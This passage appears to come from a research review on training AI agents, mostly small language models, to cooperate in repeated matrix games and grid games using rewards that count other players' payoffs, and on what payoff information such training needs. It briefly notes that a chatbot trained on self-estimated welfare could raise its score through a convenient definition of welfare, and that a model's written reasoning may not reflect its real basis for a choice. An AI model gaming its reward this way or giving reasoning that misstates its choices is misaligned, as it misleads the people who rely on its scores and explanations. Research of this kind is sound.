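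These results include no cooperation rate from before training, because untrained Gemma could not reliably produce a valid label in the test prompts. The evidence for the effect of the rewards therefore comes from comparing the trained models with each other. This is reasonably good evidence because they all started from the same model and used the same prompt and training procedure.

### Rewarding outcomes and penalising acts

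The summed reward depends on both players' payoffs, while the deontological reward depends only on the model's action and its partner's previous one. Changing the payoff table would therefore leave the deontological reward the same. This makes the deontological reward easy to specify, but it also means the model can't learn from it whether obeying the rule does any good.

The deontological reward also allows more than one perfect score. Two models that always cooperate never break the rule, and neither do two that always defect, because their partners never cooperate. Both pairs receive a deontological reward of 0 in every round, although the cooperating pair earns a total of 6 points per round and the defecting pair earns 2. The summed reward distinguishes these outcomes. The random starting rounds in Tennant and colleagues' training probably helped here, since they regularly gave the model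 a partner who had just cooperated. Without them, a pair that began by defecting could keep defecting and never incur the penalty.

The rule also refers to the previous round, while the payoffs depend on the current one, so a model that follows the rule gets 0 when a partner who cooperated last round now defects. After a partner defects, the rule lets the model protect itself, whereas the summed reward favours giving up 1 point to give a defector 4.

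A partner that moves at random shows what this costs. The table gives the average points per round for the three simple strategies that the trained models resemble:

| Strategy | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect (own-payoff reward) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat (combined reward) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Always cooperate (summed reward) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Always cooperating gives the highest total payoff, so the summed model plays optimally for its own reward. But its partner earns more than twice as much as it does, and greedy partners also exploited Piche and colleagues' summed-reward models in Trust-and-Split.

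The two moral rewards can also produce behavior that is hard to tell apart. The model trained on summed payoffs broke the deontological rule about as rarely as the models trained on the rule itself, because it hardly ever defected. The difference shows only in what a model does after a defection, or in games where defecting is better for everyone. In those games, the model trained on summed payoffs still cooperated.

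### Training with other partners

Tennant and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Gemma models learning at the same time. The own-payoff and deontological rewards gave much the same results as before. Models trained on the summed reward or the combined reward defected slightly more often than they had against tit-for-tat.

A learning partner is less predictable, which makes any reward that includes payoffs noisier. The deontological reward avoids this noise because it depends only on the history in the prompt and the model's answer. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should affect the own-payoff reward even more, and results under that reward hardly changed. The models also trained for only 3,000 rounds with a learning partner, compared with 5,000 with tit-for-tat. Part of the extra defection may reflect this shorter training, particularly under the summed reward,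 which was slow to take effect even against tit-for-tat.

The researchers also trained models against programs that always cooperate, always defect or move at random. They chart these results in an appendix without discussing them, but one can infer from the rewards what a model could learn from each partner. If these runs also had five rounds per episode and a random starting round, nine prompts in ten would show an always-cooperate partner cooperating. The deontological reward would then penalise defection in nearly every round, and the model would get almost no practice at responding to defection. Under the same settings, only one prompt in ten would show an always-defect partner cooperating. The deontological reward would be 0 in the other nine whatever the model did, so the model would learn little beyond the answer format.

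The summed reward favours cooperation with all of these partners, so a model that learns it fully will give a constant defector 4 points every round and get none itself. Training against a random partner is the most informative for the deontological and combined rewards, because both kinds of history occur equally often however the model plays.

### Retraining a selfish model

Other-regarding rewards would be more useful if they could also change a model that has already learned to be selfish. To test this, Tennant and colleagues trained each model on its own payoff for 500 episodes, then for another 500 on either the sum of both players' payoffs or the deontological penalty. They call this "unlearning", by which they mean changing the model's priorities, not erasing its knowledge.

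Retraining selfish models on either moral reward increased cooperation to some extent, both against tit-for-tat and with a learning partner. Cooperation did not rise as high as in models trained on a moral reward from the start, which the researchers put down to the retrained models having half as many episodes. But on matrix games with new labels, the retrained models played much like those that had never been selfish.

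The two rewards are hard to learn from for different reasons. A selfish model soon provokes tit-for-tat into defecting. In a five-round episode with a random start, the partner's last move is then cooperative in only about one prompt in five, and the deontological reward has no effect in the other four. The summed reward can affect learning in any round, but only if the model sometimes cooperates. If it always defects against a defector, every round sums to 2, and the model never receives the 4 it would have got by cooperating. Tennant and colleagues found that the results of retraining on the sum varied widely between runs, and they suspect the cause was slow learning from this reward.

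A further test suggests a lasting difference. Given a prompt with the partner's last move but no payoffs, models retrained on the sum answered cooperation with cooperation more often than chance. Models retrained on the deontological reward instead stood out for answering defection with defection. This is consistent with the deontological reward, which gives a selfish model no incentive to change how it treats defectors. But the selfish training lasted only 500 episodes, so the experiment doesn't show how easily retraining could reverse selfishness learned over a far longer period or from many different tasks.

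### Teaching from worked answers

A designer who can write down a preference as a formula can use supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, training the model to reproduce example answers. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They calculated the best choices in economic games under two utility functions, then fine-tuned the model on those choices and the reasoning behind them. One function, *homo economicus*, counts only the player's own payoff. The other, *homo moralis*, adds a test, inspired by Kant, of what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

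The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, who proposed *homo moralis*, express it as

$$r = (1-\kappa)\,u(x, y) + \kappa\,u(x, x)$$

where x is the player's strategy, y is the partner's, and u is the player's own payoff. The first term is what the player actually earns, the second is what it would earn if the partner did the same, and κ sets the balance between them. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game with κ at one half, the table becomes:

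| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant, as it is for any κ above 1/3. A social weight a has the same threshold in this game. Unlike a preference with a social weight, however, the *homo moralis* formula does not include the partner's payoff, so a player can cooperate under it without valuing how the partner fares.

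Lu and colleagues used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. A strategy consists of three probabilities of cooperating: when moving first, when replying to cooperation, and when replying to defection. The training examples can therefore specify separate replies to cooperation and defection, whereas a model trained on rewards has to learn them through play. The other two games were a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to return some of the proceeds, and an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split that the other can reject.

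Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o tended to cooperate more than a selfish player would and to react weakly to changes in the payoffs. The fine-tuned versions behaved more consistently and followed their assigned preferences more closely. The authors note that this is unsurprising, because the models had trained on these same games.

Tests outside those games show more about what the models learned. In one test, two models acted as competing sellers and repeatedly set prices. When the prompt subtly encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o set prices close to a monopolist's, and the selfish version set somewhat lower ones. The moral version's prices were the lowest, though still above the competitive level. When the prompt stressed competition, the selfish version priced at the Nash equilibrium and the moral version well below it.

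This benefits customers, but the *homo moralis* formula doesn't predict it. If the sellers are the only players, each earns most when both charge the monopoly price, so asking "what if we both did this?" should push prices up. The summed reward should also push prices up, because the sellers' joint profit is highest at the monopoly price. A model that charges less than the competitive price has apparently learned something other than the formula, perhaps a broader idea of acting morally that includes the customers. Training a model on explicit calculations evidently doesn't guarantee that it will apply the same calculation elsewhere.

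Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problems of noisy rewards and changing partners, and it works with little data. It mainly requires the designer to compute the right answers beforehand, which is easy in a two-action game but hard when the best move depends on how another model will adapt over many rounds.

### Describing the preference in the prompt

Researchers can also specify a model's preferences in the prompt instead of changing its weights. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. They put the social value orientations of participants in an earlier experiment into the prompts and asked the models to choose accordingly.

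They used the centipede game, a social dilemma but not a repeated matrix game. Two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Whoever ends the game takes 75% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If the first player ends it on the first turn, they get 30 points and the second player gets 10. If the first player passes and the second ends the game, the first gets 20 and the second gets 60.

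A social weight predicts how a player should behave. If a player expects its partner to end the game on the next turn, passing on turn n gives it a higher reward when

$$a > \frac{2n-1}{2n+3}$$

The required weight rises from 0.2 on the first turn (an angle of about 11°) to 0.69 on the fifth (about 35°). More caring players should therefore pass more often, and every player should become more willing to stop as the pot grows. The prompted models mostly behaved this way. At nearly every turn, higher orientations made them less likely to stop, and for a given orientation they usually became more likely to stop later in the game.

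Prompting also brought the models closer to human behaviour. The average gap between their stopping rates and people's shrank by 25% in a version of the game where neither player gets anything if nobody stops, and by 36% in a version where both then get equal shares. In the first version, though, a player that stopped at random half the time was still closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models were. The models answered without reasoning, and three of them failed most of a test on the rules.

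Saponara and colleagues measured the models' own orientations with a standard questionnaire for people, and the results changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. They conclude that the models can make choices that follow a preference described to them without having a stable one of their own. Unlike a trained preference, a prompted one is easy for a designer to inspect and adjust, but it disappears when someone changes the prompt.

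Some stronger models can follow a stated incentive very precisely, but others don't. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) used a text game in which a model either answers an easy question for 0.35 points or pays a fee to uncover a danger facing its partner. If it uncovers the danger, the team succeeds and earns 1 point, of which the model receives a stated share. With a fee of 0.10 points, the model earns more by helping only if its share is above 45%.

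GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions in which helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Some of their written explanations mentioned the loss but prioritized protecting the partner. A model that helps when this lowers its own payoff already acts, in some settings, as if it had a positive social weight before being trained on one. An experimenter who trained such a model on the summed reward and found it cooperative could easily mistake its existing behaviour for an effect of the reward.

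### Assistants, teams and larger models

*GTAlign* (2025) applies a welfare reward to interactions between a chatbot and its user. A chatbot may, for example, ask needless questions or write at length when the user wants a short answer. In *GTAlign*, the model's reasoning includes a small payoff table estimating how different kinds of reply would turn out for itself and for the user, and the model picks one that is good for both. The training reward also combines both sides' welfare. This reward is other-regarding in spirit, but the payoffs are estimates rather than points fixed by the rules of a game, so a better score could come from a more considerate reply or from a convenient definition of welfare.

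Very few studies have trained larger models, or models that reason before answering, on rewards that count other players' payoffs in repeated matrix games. No study published by October 2026 appears to have done so with a model near the frontier. Most of the direct evidence comes from Tennant and colleagues' two-billion-parameter Gemma and the models of up to about eight billion parameters that Piche and colleagues trained. Garcia Segura and colleagues also got Gemma models to cooperate, in the stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma, but they trained one model to influence how its partner learned rather than rewarding it for the partner's payoff.

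In the closest work at a larger scale, *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a team of language-model agents on a single collective reward, without crediting each agent separately, and lets them work out their own roles. According to its survey of earlier methods, few others train every agent on an unmodified shared reward. Most train only the planning agent or try to estimate each agent's contribution. The collective reward resembles the summed reward in that every agent receives the same number. But teammates working on one task have no private payoff to gain by letting the others down, so they can perform well without having to resist the temptation that defines a social dilemma.

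Reasoning models would also let researchers study the reasoning behind a model's choices, which the existing experiments leave out. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises both Tennant and colleagues and an earlier version of Lu and colleagues' work for focusing on a model's answers and disregarding how it reached them. The Gemma experiments left no reasoning to examine, because the model replied with only a label. Written reasoning might at least show whether a model was adding up both players' points, following a rule or repeating a habit, although it need not reflect what determined the model's choice.

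Piche and colleagues needed about six hours on a single H100, a processor widely used for AI training, for one run that trained a model on its own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Computing time alone therefore doesn't explain the lack of follow-up work, at least for small models.

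## What must be observed to compute the reward?

An own-payoff reward can be computed from the model's payoff alone, but an other-regarding reward also requires the partner's payoff. In the matrix-game experiments described so far, the software that ran the game looked up both payoffs, so the partner's was easy to get. It is harder to get when the partner is a person or another company's model, because the designer may not know their payoffs.

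Piche and colleagues point out that Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages only during training, and that the trained model plays using what it can observe itself. Likewise, a model trained on the summed reward needs the partner's payoffs only during training.

### When the designer knows the table

A designer who knows the payoff table and can see both moves can compute both payoffs. This still works when players have private information, as long as the software has access to it. In Trust-and-Split, neither player knows at first how much the other values the coins, but the software dealt the hands, so it can compute both scores.

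In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer who has a record of the model's own moves and points, but not of the partner's moves, can still work out the partner's points. With the 4, 3, 1, 0 table, each outcome gives the model a different score. A score of 0, for example, means that the model cooperated and the partner defected, so the partner earned 4. Each outcome also gives the model a different score in the chicken and stag hunt tables used by Tennant and colleagues. In Bach-or-Stravinsky, 0 is the only score that the model can get from more than one outcome, and the partner also gets 0 in those outcomes.

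The stag hunt used by Madhushani and colleagues is different, because a hare hunter earns 2 whatever the partner does. If the model hunts a hare, its partner may have earned 2 by doing the same or 0 by hunting the stag alone. The sum of their payoffs is therefore 4 or 2, and the model's own record isn't enough to tell which.

The software could replace the partner's missing payoff with its average. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, a hare hunter's partner earns 2(1 − p) on average, and the average sum is 4 − 2p. Training on this figure has the same average effect as training on the true sums, because the summed reward is linear in the partner's payoff. But someone has to estimate p, which may change as the partner learns. Only rounds in which the model hunts the stag reveal what the partner did, and a model that has settled on hares produces no such rounds.

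### When the partner reports its payoffs

A designer who doesn't know the partner's payoffs could ask for them. The reports then influence how the model learns to treat the partner, which gives whoever writes them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the designer uses a social weight of 0.2 in the 4, 3, 1, 0 game. With honest reports the model learns to defect, since cooperating brings a higher reward in a single round only if the weight is above 1/3. If the partner's owner doubles every reported payoff, the weight on the true payoffs is in effect 0.4, and the model learns to cooperate. The partner now earns 3 points more per round whatever it plays, and the false reports cost it nothing. (Adding the same number to every report would achieve nothing here, because the model's moves don't affect that number.)

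Under inequity aversion, the partner benefits instead from understating its payoffs. With α and β both at 0.5, the model has no reason to cooperate with a defector if the partner reports honestly. But if the partner understates every payoff by 4 points, cooperating with a defector becomes the better choice. When the model cooperates and the partner defects, both appear to have 0 points, and the model's reward is 0. When both defect, the model has 1 point and the partner appears to have −3, so the penalty for being ahead lowers the model's reward to −1. Cooperating also remains better against a cooperator, with a reward of 1 instead of 0.

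Limiting what players can report helps only partly. In Bach-or-Stravinsky, a designer could require each player's reported values for the two concerts to add up to 5. The column player, who gets 2 from Bach and 3 from Stravinsky, could still report 0 and 5. The players' true payoffs sum to 5 for either concert, but the reported payoffs sum to 3 for Bach and 7 for Stravinsky, so under the summed reward both players go to Stravinsky every time.

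Economists have studied the same problem in trade, where a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite on this setting. In general, no procedure can give both sides a reason to be honest, leave neither worse off for taking part, run without outside money and complete every trade that would benefit both. In reinforcement learning, a designer could add to the partner's reward instead of supplying outside money, but only if the designer controls the partner's training, and would then usually know the partner's payoffs anyway.

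The partner's owner has the main incentive to misreport. A false report changes what the model learns, so the benefit comes in later games. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a move only for rewards within the same game, so it would give the partner no particular incentive to learn this kind of lie.

### Inferring payoffs from moves

Another option is to infer the partner's payoffs from its actions, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This is hard in a social dilemma because the partner's actions may reflect concern for others as well as its own payoffs. A partner that keeps cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma might have a social weight above 1/3. It might also be selfish but have different payoffs from those in the table, or be selfish and patient and expect the other player to reciprocate.

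Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how well an observer can separate an agent's altruism from its intrinsic rewards. They assumed that each agent has a social weight, the weight it puts on the average payoff of the others. They proved that many different payoffs can fit the same behaviour even if the observer knows this weight. Watching the agents in different groups narrows the possibilities, since payoffs that explain how an agent plays with one partner may not explain how it plays with another. Three agents can be enough, because observing them in pairs shows each agent with two different partners. If those partners behave differently enough, the observer can recover every agent's payoffs up to a constant.

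An unknown constant added to one player's payoffs is harmless when the reward is a sum of payoffs, but it matters for inequity aversion because the penalty depends on who has more, which the constant can reverse.

A designer who takes the partner's apparent goals at face value will also count some payoffs twice. Suppose the partner maximises the sum of both players' payoffs, and the designer mistakes this sum for the partner's own payoff. A reward meant to be the plain sum then becomes

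$$r = u_{\text{own}} + (u_{\text{partner}} + u_{\text{own}}) = 2u_{\text{own}} + u_{\text{partner}}$$

which is equivalent to a social weight of one half. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, this weight turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, so the model would learn to exploit exactly the kind of partner who cares about it. Villin and Dimitrakakis report a related failure in their experiments. When they built altruistic agents from estimates that mixed up payoffs and altruism, the agents could end up working against the others.

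Their method assumes that the agents know one another's payoffs and that each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. Neither assumption fits a repeated game between strangers who reciprocate.

Kong and colleagues do not use the partner's payoffs, because their agents' gifts depend only on how much the partner's move helped the giver. To compute a gift, an agent needs its own payoffs and a way to predict the partner's moves, although the software still has to deliver the gift. The method also changes the objective, because it rewards help to the giver and ignores the partner's welfare. A partner who gains a lot from a move that makes no difference to the giver receives no gift.

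### Judging others by one's own payoffs

Mohamed and colleagues use a different approach, called self-reference. Each agent learns to predict its own payoffs from what it observes and does, then applies the same prediction to what it sees happen to the others to estimate their payoffs. They compare this to people imagining themselves in someone else's place. Their agents are small neural networks that play grid games and other simple games, so the results are not evidence about language models.

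During training, each agent receives every agent's observations and actions, but only its own payoffs. Agent i fits a model f to its own experience by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Its estimate of agent j's payoff is then

$$\hat{u}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

where o is what agent j observed, a is what it did, and o′ is what it observed next. The estimates go into an ordinary other-regarding reward in place of the true payoffs.

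This recovers the true payoffs only if the same event is worth the same to every agent. Each observation must also be centred on the agent that receives it, so that an apple one step ahead looks the same to all of them. The symmetric prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition. After an agent has cooperated with a defector and received 0, it can predict that a partner in the same position also gets 0.

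However, the agent must have had the relevant experience. Two agents that always defect only see a payoff of 1, so neither can tell what a cooperator would earn. Mohamed and colleagues had the same problem in their games, where an agent that only cleans a river may forget what an apple is worth. They therefore let each agent store up to 2,048 of its own experiences with a nonzero payoff and learn from them again. They also left out the social part of the reward for the first 20,000 steps, while the predictions were still poor.

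Some versions add a look-ahead, the forecast of future payoffs mentioned earlier. The agent computes it by applying its own critic to the other agent's next observation, which estimates the payoffs the agent would expect if it were in the other's position.

### Three games

Mohamed and colleagues used three games that call for different kinds of cooperation. In Escape Room with five agents, each agent chooses at every step whether to stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If at least three agents pull it at once, the door opens and every agent standing there gets 10 points. The best possible total is 17 points, when three agents pull the lever and the other two are at the door.

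The other two games are Cleanup, again with five agents, and Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents. Each apple is worth 1 point. In Commons Harvest, apples never regrow in a patch once the agents have picked them all. Agents can also fine one another by firing a beam, which takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

The researchers compared agents that used estimates with agents that saw everyone's true payoffs. They tuned each type on a few training runs, then trained it from scratch in eight new runs. The table shows the average payoffs of the whole group and of its poorest member under three kinds of social preference. "Concern for others" adds a weighted average of how the others are doing to the agent's own payoff, and "social value orientation" uses an angle.

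| Game and preference | Total, true payoffs | Total, estimates | Poorest agent, true payoffs | Poorest agent, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, concern for others | 17.0 | 15.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Escape Room, social value orientation | 14.9 | 4.7 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Escape Room, inequity aversion | 17.0 | 17.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Cleanup, concern for others | 1,530 | 1,286 | 0 | 83 |
| Cleanup, social value orientation | 1,405 | 1,205 | 5 | 84 |
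| Cleanup, inequity aversion | 964 | 1,353 | 96 | 252 |
| Commons Harvest, concern for others | 657 | 416 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| Commons Harvest, social value orientation | 744 | 213 | 3.2 | 24.4 |
| Commons Harvest, inequity aversion | −1,935 | 271 | −771 | 0.3 |

Agents trained only on their own payoffs earned −0.3 in Escape Room, 248 in Cleanup and 211 in Commons Harvest. So in each game, at least one kind of agent learned to cooperate without seeing anyone else's payoffs.

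In Cleanup, estimated payoffs worked about as well as true ones, and the fairer division in the rows with estimates came from how the agents used the estimates. With estimates, inequity aversion used the look-ahead, and the other two preferences acted on the update coefficient instead of the reward. The agents with true payoffs had the preference in the reward and no look-ahead. The closest comparison is concern for others, placed in the reward without a look-ahead. There the total was 1,512 with estimates and 1,530 with true payoffs, and the poorest agent got nothing in either case.

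The look-ahead probably explains much of the result for inequity aversion. It roughly doubled the Cleanup total of the agents using estimates. The researchers suspect that without it, agents with true payoffs saw cleaners as far behind, so those with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating altogether. That would have left only weak penalties to choose from.

In Escape Room, true payoffs beat estimates 17 to 0 in the same like-for-like comparison. Agents that had never left through the door had not learned that leaving had any value, so their estimates gave them no reason to help others leave. Larger groups were also harder to tune. At least one of sixteen versions with estimates reached the best total at every group size from two to twelve agents, but only two or three did with five or more agents.

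### The exception in Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest is the only game in which access to the true payoffs clearly raised the highest total. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to poor payoff estimates. The agents see this game as images, and learning to predict payoffs directly from images was too slow with the few examples available. So they instead predicted payoffs from features that the agent's network had learned for choosing moves, which were not trained to be useful for recognising payoffs. The 50-point beam penalty then dominated what the prediction model learned.

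The extra apples did little for most of the group. Among agents with true payoffs and concern for others, one agent took about 560 of the 657. Even the more equal outcomes are weak evidence of concern for others in this game, because a control that only rescaled each agent's own payoff, without information about anyone else, left its poorest agent with more than any of the social preferences did. That agent got 31 apples, out of a group total of 302.

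Inequity aversion with true payoffs failed because agents that could see exactly how far behind they were had a reason to fire at whoever was ahead, and the fines pushed the total far below zero. The agents using estimates avoided this, but tuning had also given them a smaller penalty for being behind.

### When agents see only part of the map

In the main experiments, every agent could see the whole map. Mohamed and colleagues also tested agents that could see only the 15-by-15 area around them, so each agent had to judge the others based on places it might never have seen.

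Putting concern for others in the update coefficient still worked when agents lacked the full view. In Cleanup, agents using estimated payoffs earned about 1,280, as much as with the full view. Agents given true payoffs earned about 1,900 but again left the poorest with nothing. Adding a memory to the networks raised these totals to 1,725 and 2,196, respectively. In Commons Harvest, the agents using estimates earned 646 without a memory and 482 with one, compared with 187 for selfish agents.

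Agents trained with inequity aversion and the look-ahead earned a total of zero in Cleanup. They failed because the look-ahead required judging another agent's prospects from an unfamiliar patch of map. Their payoff estimates were accurate, with a correlation with the true payoffs that stayed at 0.98 or higher. Removing the look-ahead raised the total to 111. Agents given the true payoffs also did better without it, earning 573 rather than zero. Estimating what a partner has just earned can therefore be much easier than estimating how well placed it is to earn more.

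Even with an accurate record of past payoffs, agents can fail to coordinate. With inequity aversion, a ledger of estimated earnings that carried over between games led the agents in Escape Room to share the lever in all eight runs. The poorest agent then averaged 1.3 points, but the total fell from 17 to about 13. In a check on agents with concern for others, replacing the private ledgers with a single ledger of true earnings made almost no difference. The agents still had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Exactly three of them pulled the lever at the first step in only 18% of games, the rate expected if each had decided independently.

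### Partners with different tastes

Self-reference breaks down when the same event is worth different amounts to different players. In Bach-or-Stravinsky, a row player that judges its partner by its own tastes scores the two meetings like this:

| Outcome | True sum | Sum as the row player estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Both at Bach | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Both at Stravinsky | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
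| Different concerts | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sum is twice the row player's own payoff, so training on it is equivalent to training on the own-payoff reward. The column player makes the same mistake, and its estimate is twice its own payoff. The true sums would reward both players equally for meeting at either concert, but the estimates reward each player more for meeting at its favourite and ignore the partner's actual payoff.

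Inequity aversion does no better. An agent that always gets its favourite concert estimates that its partner receives the same payoff, so it detects no inequity and has no incentive to take turns. Describing the concerts as "my favourite concert" and "the other one" would fix this. The agent's model could learn that these are worth 3 and 2 and estimate the partner's payoff correctly, but the agent would then need to be told which concert is the partner's favourite.

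Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder difference in Cleanup by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents. Again, the poorest agent scored higher in groups using estimates than in groups using true payoffs: 101 points versus 1 with concern for others, 121 versus 16 with social value orientation, and 224 versus 117 with inequity aversion. But this was not a demanding test, because neither kind of group gave more apples to the agents that valued them more. Knowing the true values therefore made no visible difference to how the apples were divided. It remains unknown whether self-reference misleads agents that would otherwise act on the true values.

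Language models seem to make the same assumption without any training. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play two repeated market games without telling them how much the other players valued the goods. In their written reasoning, the models used their own valuation in place of everyone else's. When they could see only market totals, not individual players' actions, they gave less weight to the joint payoff and wrote that they could not estimate it reliably. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from the models' explanations and from formulas that Yao and colleagues fitted to the models' play.

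### Why a correct average can mislead

An estimate of the partner's payoff can be right on average and still produce the wrong reward. Suppose an agent earns 2 points while its partner earns either 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell which. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average, 2. The next table compares the average of the true reward with the reward computed from that prediction.

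| Reward | True average | Computed from the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 |
| Product | 4 | 4 |
| Inequity aversion (α = β = 0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| Worse-off player's payoff | 1 | 2 |

The sum and the product are correct because, with the agent's own payoff fixed, both change at a constant rate as the partner's payoff rises. Inequity aversion has a kink where the two payoffs are equal, because raising the partner's payoff narrows the gap up to that point and widens it afterward. The agent is actually 2 points ahead half the time and 2 points behind the other half, and it pays a penalty in both cases. The partner's predicted payoff equals the agent's own, so the reward computed from the prediction includes no penalty.

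This can change what the agent learns. Suppose another action would give both players 1.5 points for certain. The inequity-averse agent should prefer it, since 1.5 is more than 1. But training on the prediction gives the uncertain outcome a reward of 2, which makes it look better. Any error of this kind overstates the reward, because averaging the payoffs can reduce the measured inequality but never increase it.

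Using an average payoff does no harm if all the possible payoffs fall on one side of the kink. For example, a hare hunter always gets 2, and its partner gets either 0 or 2, so the partner never gets more. In other cases, the agent could predict the probability of each possible payoff, compute the reward for each and then take the average. Mohamed and colleagues mention the problem as a caveat. It probably mattered little in their games, because a visible event such as eating an apple usually determines what an agent has earned.

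### What is missing for language models

No study published by October 2026 appears to vary which payoffs are visible while a language model is learning. The closest training experiments keep visibility constant. Bergemann and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to bargain over a price, and always hid each side's limit from the other. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four Gemma 4 models, the largest with 31 billion parameters, as sellers that knew their own priorities but not the buyer's. The reward depended on the seller's own result, so computing it never required the buyer's payoff.

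Other researchers have varied what a model knows about its partner, but only after training. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by about 0.07 and slightly lowered the seller's. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) varies how much the prompt tells a model about the other negotiator, using five levels at test time. Piche and colleagues did train models on two games, Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split, one with public values and the other with private values. But the games also use different goods, and only Trust-and-Split allows messages, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the other player's values.

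In matrix games, researchers have so far changed the payoffs or how they are presented. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on single-round games and randomly transforms the payoffs without changing the equilibria. Garcia Segura and colleagues included the full payoff table in every prompt but varied its layout and the order of the actions. Even these changes made the models play very differently at the start of training. An experiment that deleted the partner's payoffs from the prompt would therefore also need a control for the change in wording.

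## What must the model see while it plays?

The software that computes a reward can use both players' payoffs, but the model chooses its moves from the prompt alone. How much the prompt must contain depends on the reward, because each reward has its own best policy and some policies need much more information than others.

### From the reward to the prompt

| Reward and game | What the best move depends on | What the prompt needs |
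|---|---|---|
| Sum, prisoner's dilemma (4, 3, 1, 0) | Nothing that has happened so far | No history |
| Penalty for betraying a cooperator, with or without own payoff | The partner's last move | One move |
| Sum, chicken | Who defected last | Both players' last moves |
| Own payoff over many rounds | How the partner responds to the model | Several rounds |
| Inequity aversion, round by round | How likely the partner is to cooperate | Several rounds |
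| Inequity aversion, running total | The same, and who is ahead by how much | Several rounds and the current gap |

In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, the summed reward always favours cooperation, so a model trained on it only has to know which label means cooperation. In Chicken, however, the sum is highest when exactly one player defects. Two identical models that can't see earlier rounds can only randomise. They do best by defecting one time in six, for an average total of 4.17 points per round. If they can see the last round, they can keep or swap roles as soon as their moves differ, and earn a total of 5 per round from then on.

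If the reward depends on running totals, the model needs to see more than a short history. Suppose the partner exploited the model in the first round of the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, and both have cooperated for the ten rounds since. The model is 4 points behind, but a ten-round history shows only cooperation, so the players look tied. With α and β at 0.5 and no fading of old payoffs, the model would get a higher reward in the current round by defecting. If old payoffs fade by 10% per round, 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds. Including the gap in the prompt as a single number solves the problem.

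### Training on information that the prompt leaves out

A model can learn from information it never sees during play, such as the partner's advantages in Advantage Alignment. This works for Piche and colleagues because the model has to respond to the partner's moves, which are in its history. The hidden advantages only affect which responses training reinforces.

In general, training favours the action that earns the most reward on average across all the hidden situations behind the same prompt. Nothing is lost if one action is best in all of them. Otherwise, the model learns a compromise. Take the running-total reward again, with a cooperating partner and a prompt that shows only the last round. In half the games the players are level, and in the other half the model is 4 points behind:

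| | Level | 4 points behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The model learns to defect in both cases, although it should cooperate when the players are level. More training would not help, because the two prompts are identical.

### The payoff table

A model trained on a single payoff table can learn which action label to choose without seeing any payoffs. If the payoffs vary between games, the model needs to see its own, and it also needs to see its partner's if the reward counts them. For example, dividing the partner's points by ten can change which action gives the higher combined total, but a prompt that shows only the model's own payoffs would stay the same.

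Models respond to the numbers in a game's payoff table even when they have only been prompted, not trained on the game. *FAIRGAME* (2025) gave several such models standard, harsh and mild versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On average they were more selfish in the harsh version and more cooperative in the mild one, though Mistral Large cooperated about as much in the harsh version as in the standard one.

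Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave the models no payoff table. Groups of prompted models shared a fish stock and chose how hard to fish. They saw the state of the stock, their own recent results, a sample of other players' results and a norm that the group had voted for. They did not see how effort translated into catch or how the stock regrew. The researchers counted the rounds until the stock ran out or the first player starved, up to a limit of 50. When the stock regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. When the stock regrew slowly, runs with smaller models ended early. The researchers did not test a version with an explicit table, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have helped.

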